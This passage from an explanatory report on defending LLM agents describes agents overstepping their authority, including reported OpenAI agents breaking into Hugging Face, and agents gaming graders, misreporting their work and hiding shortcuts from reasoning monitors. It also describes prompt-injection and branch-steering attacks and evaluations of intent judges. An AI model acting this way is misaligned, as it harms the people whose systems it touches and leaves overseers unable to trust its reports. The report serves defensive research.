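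In one example, an agent reads a secret from the file key.txt, and TACIT returns the secret inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code cannot take the secret out, but it can pass the wrapper a function to apply to the secret. The result stays inside the wrapper. The wrapper accepts only pure functions, meaning functions that hold no capabilities and so have no side effects.

The compiler enforces this through types. A pure function from text to text has the type `String -> String`. If the agent instead writes a function that saves the text to a file `f`, the compiler works out its type as `String ->{f} String`, where the braces record that it uses `f`. The wrapper requires the first type, so the program never runs. The same rule applies to everything else the agent might try with the key:

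| What the agent's code tries to do with the key | What happens |
|---|---|
| Count its characters | The count comes back, still wrapped |
| Write it to an ordinary file | The compiler rejects the program |
| Send it over the network | The compiler rejects the program |
| Ask a trusted local model about it | The answer comes back wrapped |
| Print it | The user's screen shows the key; the agent's model receives only asterisks |

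The compiler also prevents code from keeping a capability for later. TACIT grants access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any program that would carry the access out of that block. It also bans features of Scala, such as unchecked type conversions, that could stop it from tracking a capability.

TACIT would also help the "payments" agent, which under plain label tracking could push nothing after reading a customer's record. If TACIT wrapped the customer table, the agent's model would never receive the record in readable form, so the agent could still push an unrelated bug fix. But it could not push a fix based on the record's contents, because anything it derived from them would stay wrapped.

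### How TACIT performed

Odersky and colleagues assume that the model running the agent may be fully on the attacker's side. They gave agents a software project containing a folder of secrets and ran 131 trials for each of two models. In 120 of these, they paired an ordinary task with an injection. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them. The table gives the percentage of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

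| Model | Trials | With the wrapper | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injections | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hostile requests | 100 | 81.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injections | 100 | 97.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Hostile requests | 100 | 27.3 |

The injection trials are weak evidence for the wrapper's effect, since the models resisted nearly all of them without it. The hostile requests are more informative, because MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of 11 cases without the wrapper and in none with it. A correct compiler should produce these perfect scores, so they mainly test whether TACIT works as designed. They do not cover timing leaks, which Odersky and colleagues exclude.

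The agents stayed useful with the wrapper: Claude completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0%. Both did better than without it, one slightly and the other considerably. On a simulated customer-service benchmark, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way, and they had to correct and resubmit fewer than 8% of their programs. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax's score dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%.

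Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo and compared it with CaMeL's published results for the same two models. One attack succeeded against each system in 1,926 trials. In TACIT's case, the policy allowed the agent to quote hotel reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation. The researchers describe the task completion rates as comparable, but individual results differ widely. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81.4% of workspace tasks and TACIT 52.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed 1.4% of travel tasks and TACIT 64.3%. Neither design is clearly more useful on this evidence.

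### Agents that operate a screen

A computer-use agent works through screenshots, clicks and typing instead of named tools. This makes isolation harder, because such an agent normally looks at the screen before every step, and the screen may contain text from strangers. Policies are also harder to write, because a click at the same coordinates could log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is there.

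Foerster and colleagues nevertheless adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to this setting. In the CaMeL version, the planner writes a complete plan without looking at the screen, with branches for what the agent might find. At each point, an isolated vision model describes the screen, another isolated query checks whether the description fits what the planner predicted, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran.

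On OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, the design reportedly retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models if it gets five attempts at each task and any success counts. Of the 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed, the protected version finished 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The reported improvement for a small open model also depends on allowing three attempts. A user would need a reliable way to pick the successful attempt, and failed attempts could still have clicked on things.

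The CaMeL version, which planned in advance, also used far fewer tokens than the FIDES version. It used 1.9 times as many as an unprotected agent, while FIDES used almost 30 times as many because it sent the planner the whole history at every step.

An injection on the screen cannot add a step to the plan, but misleading content can make the vision model describe the screen incorrectly, so that the interpreter follows a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but attacks got past both defences. Broader checks would have caught more attacks but would have interrupted too many harmless tasks.

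Branch steering is a larger version of the problem with yes-or-no answers in FIDES. The attacker can choose only among actions the planner wrote down, so the danger depends on those actions. Because the plan exists before the run, a person or program can inspect it and remove any branch that would do serious harm if the agent took it by mistake.

### Agents that write their own tools

Some agents now save notes, write new tools for themselves and start other agents. If the surrounding software permits every tool the model can call, an agent can increase its own authority by writing a tool. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) describes a runtime (the software an agent runs on) that separates what an agent can ask for from what it may affect and where its data may go.

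Before an operation goes ahead, the runtime checks that the agent holds a capability for that particular resource, that the operation falls within the current task's limits, that a fixed policy or a person has approved it, and that the agent's budget covers it. Every check must succeed, so a person's approval does not make up for a missing capability. The same checks apply to new tools.

The runtime checks outgoing data separately, by labeling the data and comparing the label with a list of recipients that the operator maintains. The model cannot declare a recipient trusted, and a tool that sends to several recipients has to list all of them. A helper agent can receive only authority that its parent already has. If the operator restores an agent from a saved copy, the agent does not regain permissions withdrawn after the copy was made.

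Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 33 test tasks. In a smaller set of workflow tests with a real model, all 12 runs were safe. Zhang acknowledges that these results describe one configuration and are not general failure rates. Even if the true failure rate were one in ten, 12 safe runs out of 12 would not be surprising.

### What each design has to trust

These designs replace trust in one model's judgement with trust in particular pieces of software and in the people who configure them:

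| Design | What has to be right | What can happen if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM | The controller | Untrusted text reaches the model that has tools |
| FIDES | The labels, the tool policies and the planning model | A call that the rules should block goes ahead |
| CaMeL | The interpreter, the tags, the tool policies and the planning model | A document goes to an address that a stranger supplied |
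| TACIT | The compiler, the tool library, the software that runs the code and the local model's isolation | Classified text escapes from its wrapper |
| Agent libOS | The runtime, the operating system, the recipient list and the connected services | Data reaches a recipient that the operator wrongly cleared |

The table omits the user, whose requests the Dual LLM pattern, FIDES and CaMeL all treat as trustworthy. In Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials, the harmful request came from an employee. A planner that follows trusted requests would plan to upload the credentials, and a policy satisfied by either label rule would allow it. TACIT does not assume that the user is trustworthy. If the credentials were in a folder marked as classified, the compiler would reject the upload no matter who requested it.

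TACIT wraps only files from folders that the operator has designated, so a password that a developer pasted into an ordinary settings file would reach the model as plain text. FIDES and CaMeL have the same weakness, because their protection depends on data being labelled correctly. Costa and colleagues mention that a company could raise a document's label from untrusted to trusted after a prompt-injection detector has cleared it. This would let the agent do more, but the security guarantee would then be only as good as the detector.

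None of the designs ensures that a summary is accurate. An instruction in the stranger's email could make the isolated model leave out a delay or write nothing, and the assistant would still send the result to the right manager with the right tool. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the message text to be trusted. The assistant could then no longer send the manager a summary that draws on a stranger's email. A less drastic option is to show the low-integrity label next to the summary, so the reader knows that an outsider may have influenced it.

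An operator can also grant too much authority. TACIT lets agents run outside programs from an approved list, but the compiler cannot check what those programs do. Approving a tool that can run arbitrary scripts would give the agent most of the abilities the compiler had blocked. Odersky and colleagues recommend listing only narrow commands and adding a sandbox for sensitive work. Zhang likewise notes that the runtime cannot stop an approved recipient from forwarding the data.

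Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL needs one for each tool, and Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an organisation with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison is uneasy about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, and says he finds them hard himself after two decades in the field.

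## Deciding when restricted data may be released

An agent that could never release restricted data could not do many ordinary jobs. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification*, a survey of research on this problem, that some systems would be useless if they revealed nothing about their secrets. A payroll system that publishes the average salary reveals a little about every salary. A company that sells confidential reports has to release a report when a customer pays for it.

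The office assistant has the same difficulty. If Ben sent his Project X email only to the user, the reader rule blocks the summary for the manager. Someone has to decide whether to make an exception, so outbound control still requires some judgement. That judgement is narrower than working out what a model intends, because it concerns one piece of text, one recipient and a known set of sources.

### Two ways to relax a label

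Declassification is a deliberate, authorised decision to relax the confidentiality label on data, such as letting the manager read a summary of Ben's email. Endorsement is the counterpart for integrity. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, by Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, describes it as treating information as more trustworthy than whatever influenced it. For example, a company endorses a supplier's emailed price list when it lets an agent use the list to place orders.

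Neither decision implies the other. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small programming language for agents, gives the example of a secret password that is just as secret after it is endorsed. In this language, an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data caused the program to reach it, so a stranger's email cannot get itself marked as trusted.

### What a release rule has to settle

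Sabelfeld and Sands sort release rules by what information goes out, who releases it, where in the system this happens and when. For an agent that sends messages, a rule needs to answer four questions:

| Question | A possible answer for Ben's email | What could happen without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What may go out? | The new launch date | The agent forwards Ben's complaints about a colleague |
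| To whom? | The manager's exact address | A client with the same first name gets the summary |
| By whose authority? | The user's, for project mail between staff | The model approves its own request |
| Under whose influence? | Only the user's and other staff's | A stranger's email determines which sentences go out |

A release rule can be precise on one point and still allow a leak because it omits another. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase, for its records. Because the rule doesn't specify who chooses the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones with each purchase and collect the whole number.

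The easiest question to overlook is whether an attacker can influence the release. Security researchers call a release "robust" if an attacker can affect neither the data that goes out nor the decision to release it. Costa and colleagues note that the trusted-action rule alone achieves a form of robustness.

Cecchetti and colleagues add a matching condition that nobody should endorse data its supplier could have built from secrets the supplier cannot read. They describe a sealed-bid auction whose software lets Bob submit "Alice's bid plus one" without knowing what Alice bid. If the auctioneer endorses that as a genuine bid, Bob always wins. A purchasing agent that holds quotes from several vendors could make the same mistake by letting one vendor's quote refer to another's.

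The model can help prepare a release but cannot authorize it. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a narrow value, such as a date range or a file path. The proposal stays untrusted until fixed code has standardized it, checked it against trusted data and issued a release for one specific destination. The model's written explanation of why the release is acceptable is still treated as ordinary data, however persuasive it is.

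### How much the layout of agents can help

As restrictive labels spread further, people have to consider more exceptions. Gregory and colleagues also used their simulations to measure how much a better layout of agents can reduce the spread. They generated random tasks, divided each task's tool calls among several agents, and marked some calls as sources of sensitive data. Because the simulations didn't need a language model, the researchers could simulate ten million runs for each layout.

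They compared each layout with an ideal one, which has a direct link wherever one agent needs another's results and no other links. The table gives the results for five working agents and tasks of 20 calls, four of them sensitive:

| Layout | How messages travel | Extra calls under a sensitive label |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | Every agent can contact every other | About none |
| Ring | Each agent contacts two neighbours | 3 percentage points |
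| Hierarchy | Through managers and a supervisor | 4 points |
| Star | Through one coordinator | 5 points |

Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between link density (the share of possible links that exist) and lost usefulness was −0.96. Denser layouts almost always lost less usefulness, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how much less, and the differences in the table are only a few points.

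Links also take effort to monitor, and a fully connected mesh grows from 10 links with 5 agents to 190 with 20. Sparser random layouts came close to the mesh's results with far fewer links. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced the spread in every layout.

Even the ideal layout could not prevent label creep, because an agent that needs sensitive data has to take on that data's label. Three systems from 2026 deal with the labels that remain. One gives the agent ways to recover from a refusal, one plans to need fewer approvals, and one compares each outgoing message with its sources.

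### APPA: ways to recover from a refusal

A label check that only refuses can leave an agent stuck. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a checker that also works out what would make the refused call acceptable. They prove that reading more data never fixes a call that fails a trust or recipient rule, since reading can only make the label stricter. The remedies have to come from steps that the operator set up in advance. Depending on why the call failed, the agent may be able to:

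- complete an earlier step that the policy requires, such as logging a legal review before sending contract terms
- get approval for this one call
- have a trusted program remove the restricted parts of the data
- do the restricted reading in a separate branch of the conversation.

The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label. Anything the agent reads there tightens only the branch's label. Before the agent starts reading, the main agent sets a format for the answer, such as a number or a choice from a short list. When the branch ends, the software keeps the answer and discards the rest.

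In one example, an agent has to read a customer's support ticket and later file a public bug report. Reading the ticket in the main conversation would bar it from posting publicly, but it can still file the report if it reads the ticket in a branch and brings back only permitted details.

The format limits how much information is returned, but the answer may still be false, as with the restricted answers in FIDES. The operator has to decide in advance whether to trust such an answer and who may read it. Discarding a branch does not undo actions already taken in it, such as sending an email.

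An approval in APPA covers one exact call and doesn't change the conversation's label, so the agent can't reuse it. The operator chooses a fixed rule, a person or another model to give approvals, and each has a written limit on what it may approve. A model can still approve something wrongly, but only within its limit.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on 20 office scenarios they designed, such as sending each employee only their own performance review. The agents completed 89% of 600 runs, and no attack succeeded. With enforcement off, they completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in at least 30% of runs. Completion depended on giving agents ways to continue after a refusal. With one of the models, it fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without the other remedies.

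On a benchmark that Kravchenko and colleagues did not design, APPA again stopped every attack but completed only 64% to 77% of tasks, compared with 83% to 98% for an unprotected agent. Part of this gap comes from correct answers that lacked the exact phrase the scoring software expected. Two configurations based on FIDES did much worse on the office scenarios. However, Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for those configurations and left out several rules that the scenarios test, so the comparison is weak evidence of how FIDES would perform with better policies.

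They did not use AgentDojo, the source of many of the results in the previous two sections, partly because its attacks no longer work on current models. None of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in 160 runs without a defence. Stopping every AgentDojo attack on such a model is therefore very little evidence that a new defence works.

### Prudentia: planning for fewer approvals

Users who get too many security prompts start approving them without much thought, a problem Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Suppose a user gets 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A harmful one arrives about once a month, after hundreds of requests that the user was right to approve.

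The Prudentia planner is designed to request human approval less often. It builds on FIDES but, unlike FIDES, shows the model the labels and the policy for each tool. Before opening a hidden variable, the model must write down why it needs the contents and which tools it will call afterwards.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows. Suppose an email from outside the company contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential tool call. If the agent opens the email without an endorsement, its conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls, whereas endorsing the email first takes only one decision.

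The table compares Prudentia with FIDES on AgentDojo. The request counts are totals for all the tasks that each agent completed, out of 97:

| Model | Requests to the user, FIDES | Requests to the user, Prudentia | Completed without help, FIDES | Completed without help, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

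Planning around the rules helped the stronger models a lot but made GPT-4o worse. In the one case Kolluri and colleagues could estimate, it also cost roughly twice as much per task as FIDES. Real use would probably produce more requests than the reported counts, which leave out failed tasks, where agents often kept trying blocked actions.

Endorsement reduces the number of requests by having each decision cover more, so a mistake can do more harm. Wrongly approving one call allows one bad action, whereas endorsing an email without noticing a hidden instruction makes the whole conversation trusted again. The instruction could then direct the agent to send private data to anyone, because Prudentia requires a call that sends data to pass only one of the two label rules. An endorsement request should therefore make clear that the user may also be deciding about confidentiality.

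Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar shortcut for declassification. They prefer a person to approve each call because whether it is appropriate to share private information depends heavily on the situation. They also warn that an attacker might manipulate what an approval request displays. They suggest that the request include the data's labels and origin, which an attacker cannot change, but leave the design to future work.

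### FlowSeal: checking a message against its sources

FlowSeal, the record-protecting defence from Shim and colleagues, uses a separate model to judge whether a particular sentence reveals a particular secret, which neither planning nor branches can settle. When the agent tries to send something to a recipient whom the owner has neither approved nor blocked, code pauses the call and gives the model the proposed output and every protected record that may have influenced it. The model never receives the conversation, so the person asking cannot argue with it, and it can answer only "safe" or "blocked".

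A checker that has the sources can catch leaks that contain no sensitive words. In one of the attacks that Shim and colleagues devised, an outsider asks the agent to tidy a shared page that mixes true and false claims about someone's health. The agent deletes the false ones, so the outsider can infer that whatever remains is true. A filter that looks only for sensitive text in the agent's output would miss this leak, but a checker that also has the health records can detect it.

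This attack and two others extracted 44% to 76% of the protected items from an agent that relied on detailed written instructions about consent, and 0.5% to 2.3% when FlowSeal was used. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the page-tidying attack got 35% of the items past an existing defence and none past FlowSeal.

Much of this result depends on the checker's judgement. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a rule that allowed everything reaching it, leaks rose to about 25% in the attack they used for this test. When they used a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. The checker can miss a secret inside a reworded sentence, or block a message that merely mentions a record. It might also miss a secret that someone splits across several harmless-looking messages.

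FlowSeal also leads agents to withhold data they should share, which would be a serious fault in an office assistant. In another test, the data's owner would consent if the agent asked. Agents with FlowSeal disclosed 33% of the items they should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, largely because they asked for consent less often.

In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, ordinary code checks each tool call against the policy before running it, and the model cannot skip the check. Shim and colleagues incorrectly argue that FIDES would be vulnerable to their attacks because the model performs all policy enforcement.

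Shim and colleagues did not test these attacks on FIDES, and some might still succeed against it. For example, FIDES would block the revealing deletions only if the company's policy counted everyone who can read the shared page as a recipient.

### Choosing between the three

The three systems ran on different tasks with different models, so their scores do not show which is best. They differ more usefully in who makes the exception and how far a mistake can spread:

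| System | When it acts | Who or what makes the exception | What a mistake can release |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | When a call breaks a rule | An approver, cleaning program or answer format that the operator set up | One call, or everything that a faulty program or format lets through |
| Prudentia | Before the agent opens untrusted data, or when a call breaks a rule | The user | One call after a wrong approval; many after a wrong endorsement |
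| FlowSeal | When a message is about to leave | A separate model, or the data's owner | One message after a wrong verdict; the chosen records after a wrong consent |

A company could combine these approaches, using branches and careful planning to reduce the number of exceptions and a checker with access to the sources to help people judge the rest. In Agent libOS, Zhang sets a sensible limit on the checker. A model that classifies content may veto a release or refer it to a person, but its approval is never enough to release restricted data. This prevents a persuasive message from getting restricted data released by convincing the model alone, though people then have to handle more requests.

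### Who writes the labels and policies

All of these systems depend on labels that somebody has to supply. FlowSeal takes many of them from information that office software already keeps, such as an email's sender, a document's access list and the user's contacts. This saves work, but an email's recipients are not always the right people to decide whether its contents may be released. If Ben writes to the user about Ana's health, Ana doesn't appear in the email's address fields, even though the information is about her.

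APPA also requires the operator to state what kind of data each tool returns, what it changes and what must be true before it runs. Suppose one tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer in a single call. A check based only on the conversation's current label would allow the call, because the agent has not read the ledger yet. APPA works out the label that the call would produce and refuses the call, but only if the operator has described the tool as reading confidential data.

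An operator can start using APPA before describing every tool. APPA marks the results of an undescribed tool as "unknown" and lets the agent work with them. When the agent tries to use those results in a call that depends on the missing label, a program chosen by the operator has to supply the label, within a preset limit. If it can't, the call fails. The operator can therefore describe the tools that send data out first, and the others as they cause refusals.

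Some labelling mistakes are much easier to notice than others:

| Mistake | What happens | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The list of permitted readers is too short | The software blocks harmless messages and asks for more approvals | The user, quickly |
| The list is too long | Data goes to the wrong person without any refusal | Perhaps nobody |
| The company marks an outside source as trusted | Hidden instructions count as trusted | Perhaps nobody, until an attack |
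| A tool's description leaves out confidential data it reads | The check before the call passes | Whoever inspects the tool's results, after the data has gone |
| Nobody registers a sensitive record | The release checker never receives it | Perhaps nobody |

Users report rules that stop their work but rarely report rules that let too much through, so an administrator who responds only to complaints will gradually loosen the policy. To counter this, the company can regularly try to send harmless test records to people who should not get them, and treat each one that arrives as a fault in the labels.

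### One release, from request to log entry

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to summarise the staff emails on Project X and send the summary to the manager. Ana emailed both the user and the manager. Ben emailed only the user, writing that the launch will slip to May because Ben is having surgery. The company requires every outgoing email to pass both the trusted-action rule and the reader rule. It lets employees share project news from colleagues' emails with their manager, but not health details.

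1. The assistant selects the two emails by their authenticated staff addresses, which leaves out the stranger's. An isolated model writes: "The launch slips to May because Ben is having surgery."
2. The assistant requests an email to the manager. The call passes the trusted-action rule, since no outsider influenced it. It fails the reader rule, because the manager is not a permitted reader of Ben's email.
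3. The software finds two possible remedies. The assistant can write a summary from Ana's email alone, or the user can approve this message under the policy on project news. The user wants Ben's news included.
4. A release checker compares the draft with both emails and flags the surgery. The user has no authority to release that detail, so the software will not offer the draft for approval.
5. The user changes the text to "The launch slips to May." The software runs all the checks again, because the text is new.
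6. Ordinary code, not the model, writes the approval request. It displays the exact text, the manager's full address, the two sources and the rule that the message would break. The user approves.
7. The software sends that text to that address once, and records the decision.

The log entry should let an auditor reconstruct the decision without asking the model to explain it. Zhang's runtime ties each release to the agent, the recipient, the exact content, the versions of the sources and the policy in force. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* also records which code made the release and which code checked it. An entry for this release might read:

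| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested by | The office assistant, on the user's behalf |
| Content | "The launch slips to May.", with a hash that would reveal any later change |
| Sources | Ana's and Ben's emails, in the versions the assistant read |
| Recipient | The manager's full address; no copies |
| Rule that refused | Permitted readers: the manager is not on the list for Ben's email |
| Authority | The user, under the project-news policy then in force |
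| Outside influence | None; the assistant did not use the stranger's email |
| Checks | First draft flagged for a health detail; no flag on the final text |
| Released by | The email gateway, once, at 10:42 |
| Labels afterwards | Unchanged |

Because the label on Ben's email has not changed, the assistant would need a new approval to send the same sentence to anyone else who isn't a permitted reader.

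## How outbound control compares with judging intent

Outbound control can take little judgement, such as deciding whether a manager may read one sentence about a launch date. Judging intent takes far more, because a model or a person must use each action's apparent purpose to decide whether it is acceptable. Coding agents already depend on intent judging. In August 2026, a model replaced the user as the usual approver of actions in Claude Code on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

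### What a judge needs to know

Claude Code's judge is called auto mode. Anthropic described in March 2026 how it handles an action:

1. Ordinary rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder.
2. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, a model gives a quick verdict. Its instructions are to block if in doubt.
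3. If the verdict is to block, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers.
4. If the second verdict is also to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the judge to approve an action. It also leaves out tool results because they could contain a hidden injection. In testing, a version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

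A flow rule need not depend on the user's request, but a judge has to work out what the user authorised, what the command will do and who owns whatever it affects. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. Whether that is acceptable depends on whose job it is, which the judge can't determine from the command alone.

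Flow rules depend on correct labels and destinations, so rephrasing a request doesn't change what they allow. They overlap a little with judging intent, because auto mode also has a list of trusted places. By default the list contains only the repository the user is working in, and a company can add its own domains and storage.

### How often judges are wrong

OpenAI's coding agent has a similar judge, called auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, measured how many harmful actions it stopped. The table sets their results beside Anthropic's:

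| Judge | Test | Harmful actions it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded its authority | 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Dangerous commands from a study with paid testers | 11% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7%, down from 12% |
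| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its authority | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

False alarms were rare. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and auto-review refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved. A false alarm also does little harm if the agent can find another way to do the job, as it did after more than half of refusals in OpenAI's internal use.

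The 17% figure comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It is still the most informative number in the table because the 52 cases were things Claude had really tried to do.

Both companies' judges did better at stopping data from leaving than at stopping an agent from overstepping. Auto-review's 0.7% miss rate covers injections that try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. When Trębacz and colleagues added injections that delete or tamper with data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, although they considered many of the extra misses too minor to matter. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that judges work best against the harms that flow rules also cover.

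Anthropic examined auto mode's misses and found that the judge had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions to fix this, but every change did more harm than good.

A judge that looks for consent can also accept it too readily. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, tested auto mode by prompting an agent to make particular tool calls. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, the text an operator uses to set up a model, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message. This is reasonable if the user knows what they are asking for, but less reasonable if they have pasted in a stranger's instructions,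 like the employee in Anthropic's credentials exercise.

People are not a reliable alternative. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's March account, and 97% according to its August one. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code, because they worked in a made-up environment where mistakes had no consequences for them.

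In the July 2026 prompt-injection evaluation, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence of how well the judge works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models without auto mode, leaving almost nothing for the judge to stop. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time in auto-review mode, which combines a reviewer with a sandbox.

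### Harm that the command does not reveal

Suppose a developer asks the "payments" agent to remove old build files, and the agent proposes the usual command, `make clean`. A file in the project determines what that command deletes. It might remove only the build files, or it might also remove the source code and its history. A judge that reads only the request and the command can't distinguish these cases, because the text is the same in both.

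Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a test of this problem with 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A judge that can't observe what the tool does has no good way to tell the two apart.

Their own system, Caper, runs the command before deciding:

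1. It saves a snapshot of the container the agent works in, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and holds back the output.
3. It writes a short report of the effects, including changed files, attempted connections and any credentials the command read.
4. A separate model compares the effects with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

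The table shows how much difference the report made. The model in the last three rows is the same one:

| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| A model that reads the whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

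Without the report, the model could prevent most of the harm only by refusing most of the harmless commands too. Predicting the commands' effects made it safer, but it still refused harmless commands as readily. Observing the effects largely solved both problems. The model lacked information in the other cases, so a stricter judge would not have been enough.

Auto mode's result probably understates how well Anthropic's product works, since Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the judge and a Chinese model as the agent. The gap was smaller on SABER, a set of 682 more varied tasks from other researchers, where harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode, 6.7% with Caper and 19.7% with no approval. Neither test included an attacker who adapts to the defence.

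### Would a judge have stopped the Hugging Face incident?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running without the company's usual reviewer. OpenAI later ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

This is encouraging, but the test was preliminary and retrospective. The records can't show what the agents would have tried after a refusal, because nothing refused them. The test also used runs that OpenAI already knew contained serious misconduct, so it can't show how many alarms the reviewer would have raised on ordinary research, or whether anyone would have acted on them. In June, staff investigated an alarm and let the run continue.

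OpenAI also built a new evaluation to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. It found that the rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products than when it ran with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

The hundredfold drop, however, shows that the setup changed how the model behaved before any reviewer had to catch it, so it is not evidence about judging intent. It also comes from an evaluation that OpenAI designed after the incident to measure this particular behaviour. A large relative drop can still leave a real risk. If 5% of runs had attacked infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would leave one run in 2,000, and a large evaluation can involve thousands of runs.

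### When the model's reasoning misleads

Some judges also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that the models in the incident were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to trick the automated graders. But a judge can rely on such reasoning only as long as models keep writing down what they are doing.

Training can weaken that habit. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its score. In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google compares the beginning of the run with the end:

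| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of answers that suggest the model took a shortcut to a high score | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model apparently took more shortcuts but wrote less about them, so a judge that counted suspicious words would have scored the change as an improvement. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

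In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the score, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the scoring is a likely cause. The run was small and was not part of any released model. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts in its reasoning, so reading it was still useful.

For this reason, developers generally try not to train on a model's reasoning, but they can do so by accident. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had done this in a fraction of its training runs because of several configuration errors. A company that buys access to a model usually can't check whether this happened.

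Reasoning can also be uninformative when the model isn't hiding anything. *why do models task game*, an Alignment Forum study mainly of the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, looks at agents that misreport their own work. Often the reasoning before a false report contains no plan to deceive, only a remark such as "Let me summarize what I've done."

None of this affects a firewall. Auto mode gets some of the same protection by ignoring the agent's reasoning, though it still has to interpret the user's words. But it also misses problems that appear in an agent's reasoning and not in its actions, so Anthropic treats reading the reasoning and judging the actions as complementary.

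### Harm without a forbidden flow

The strongest objection to outbound control is that an agent can delete files, sabotage code, give false advice or misuse a permitted channel without sending any data to the wrong place.

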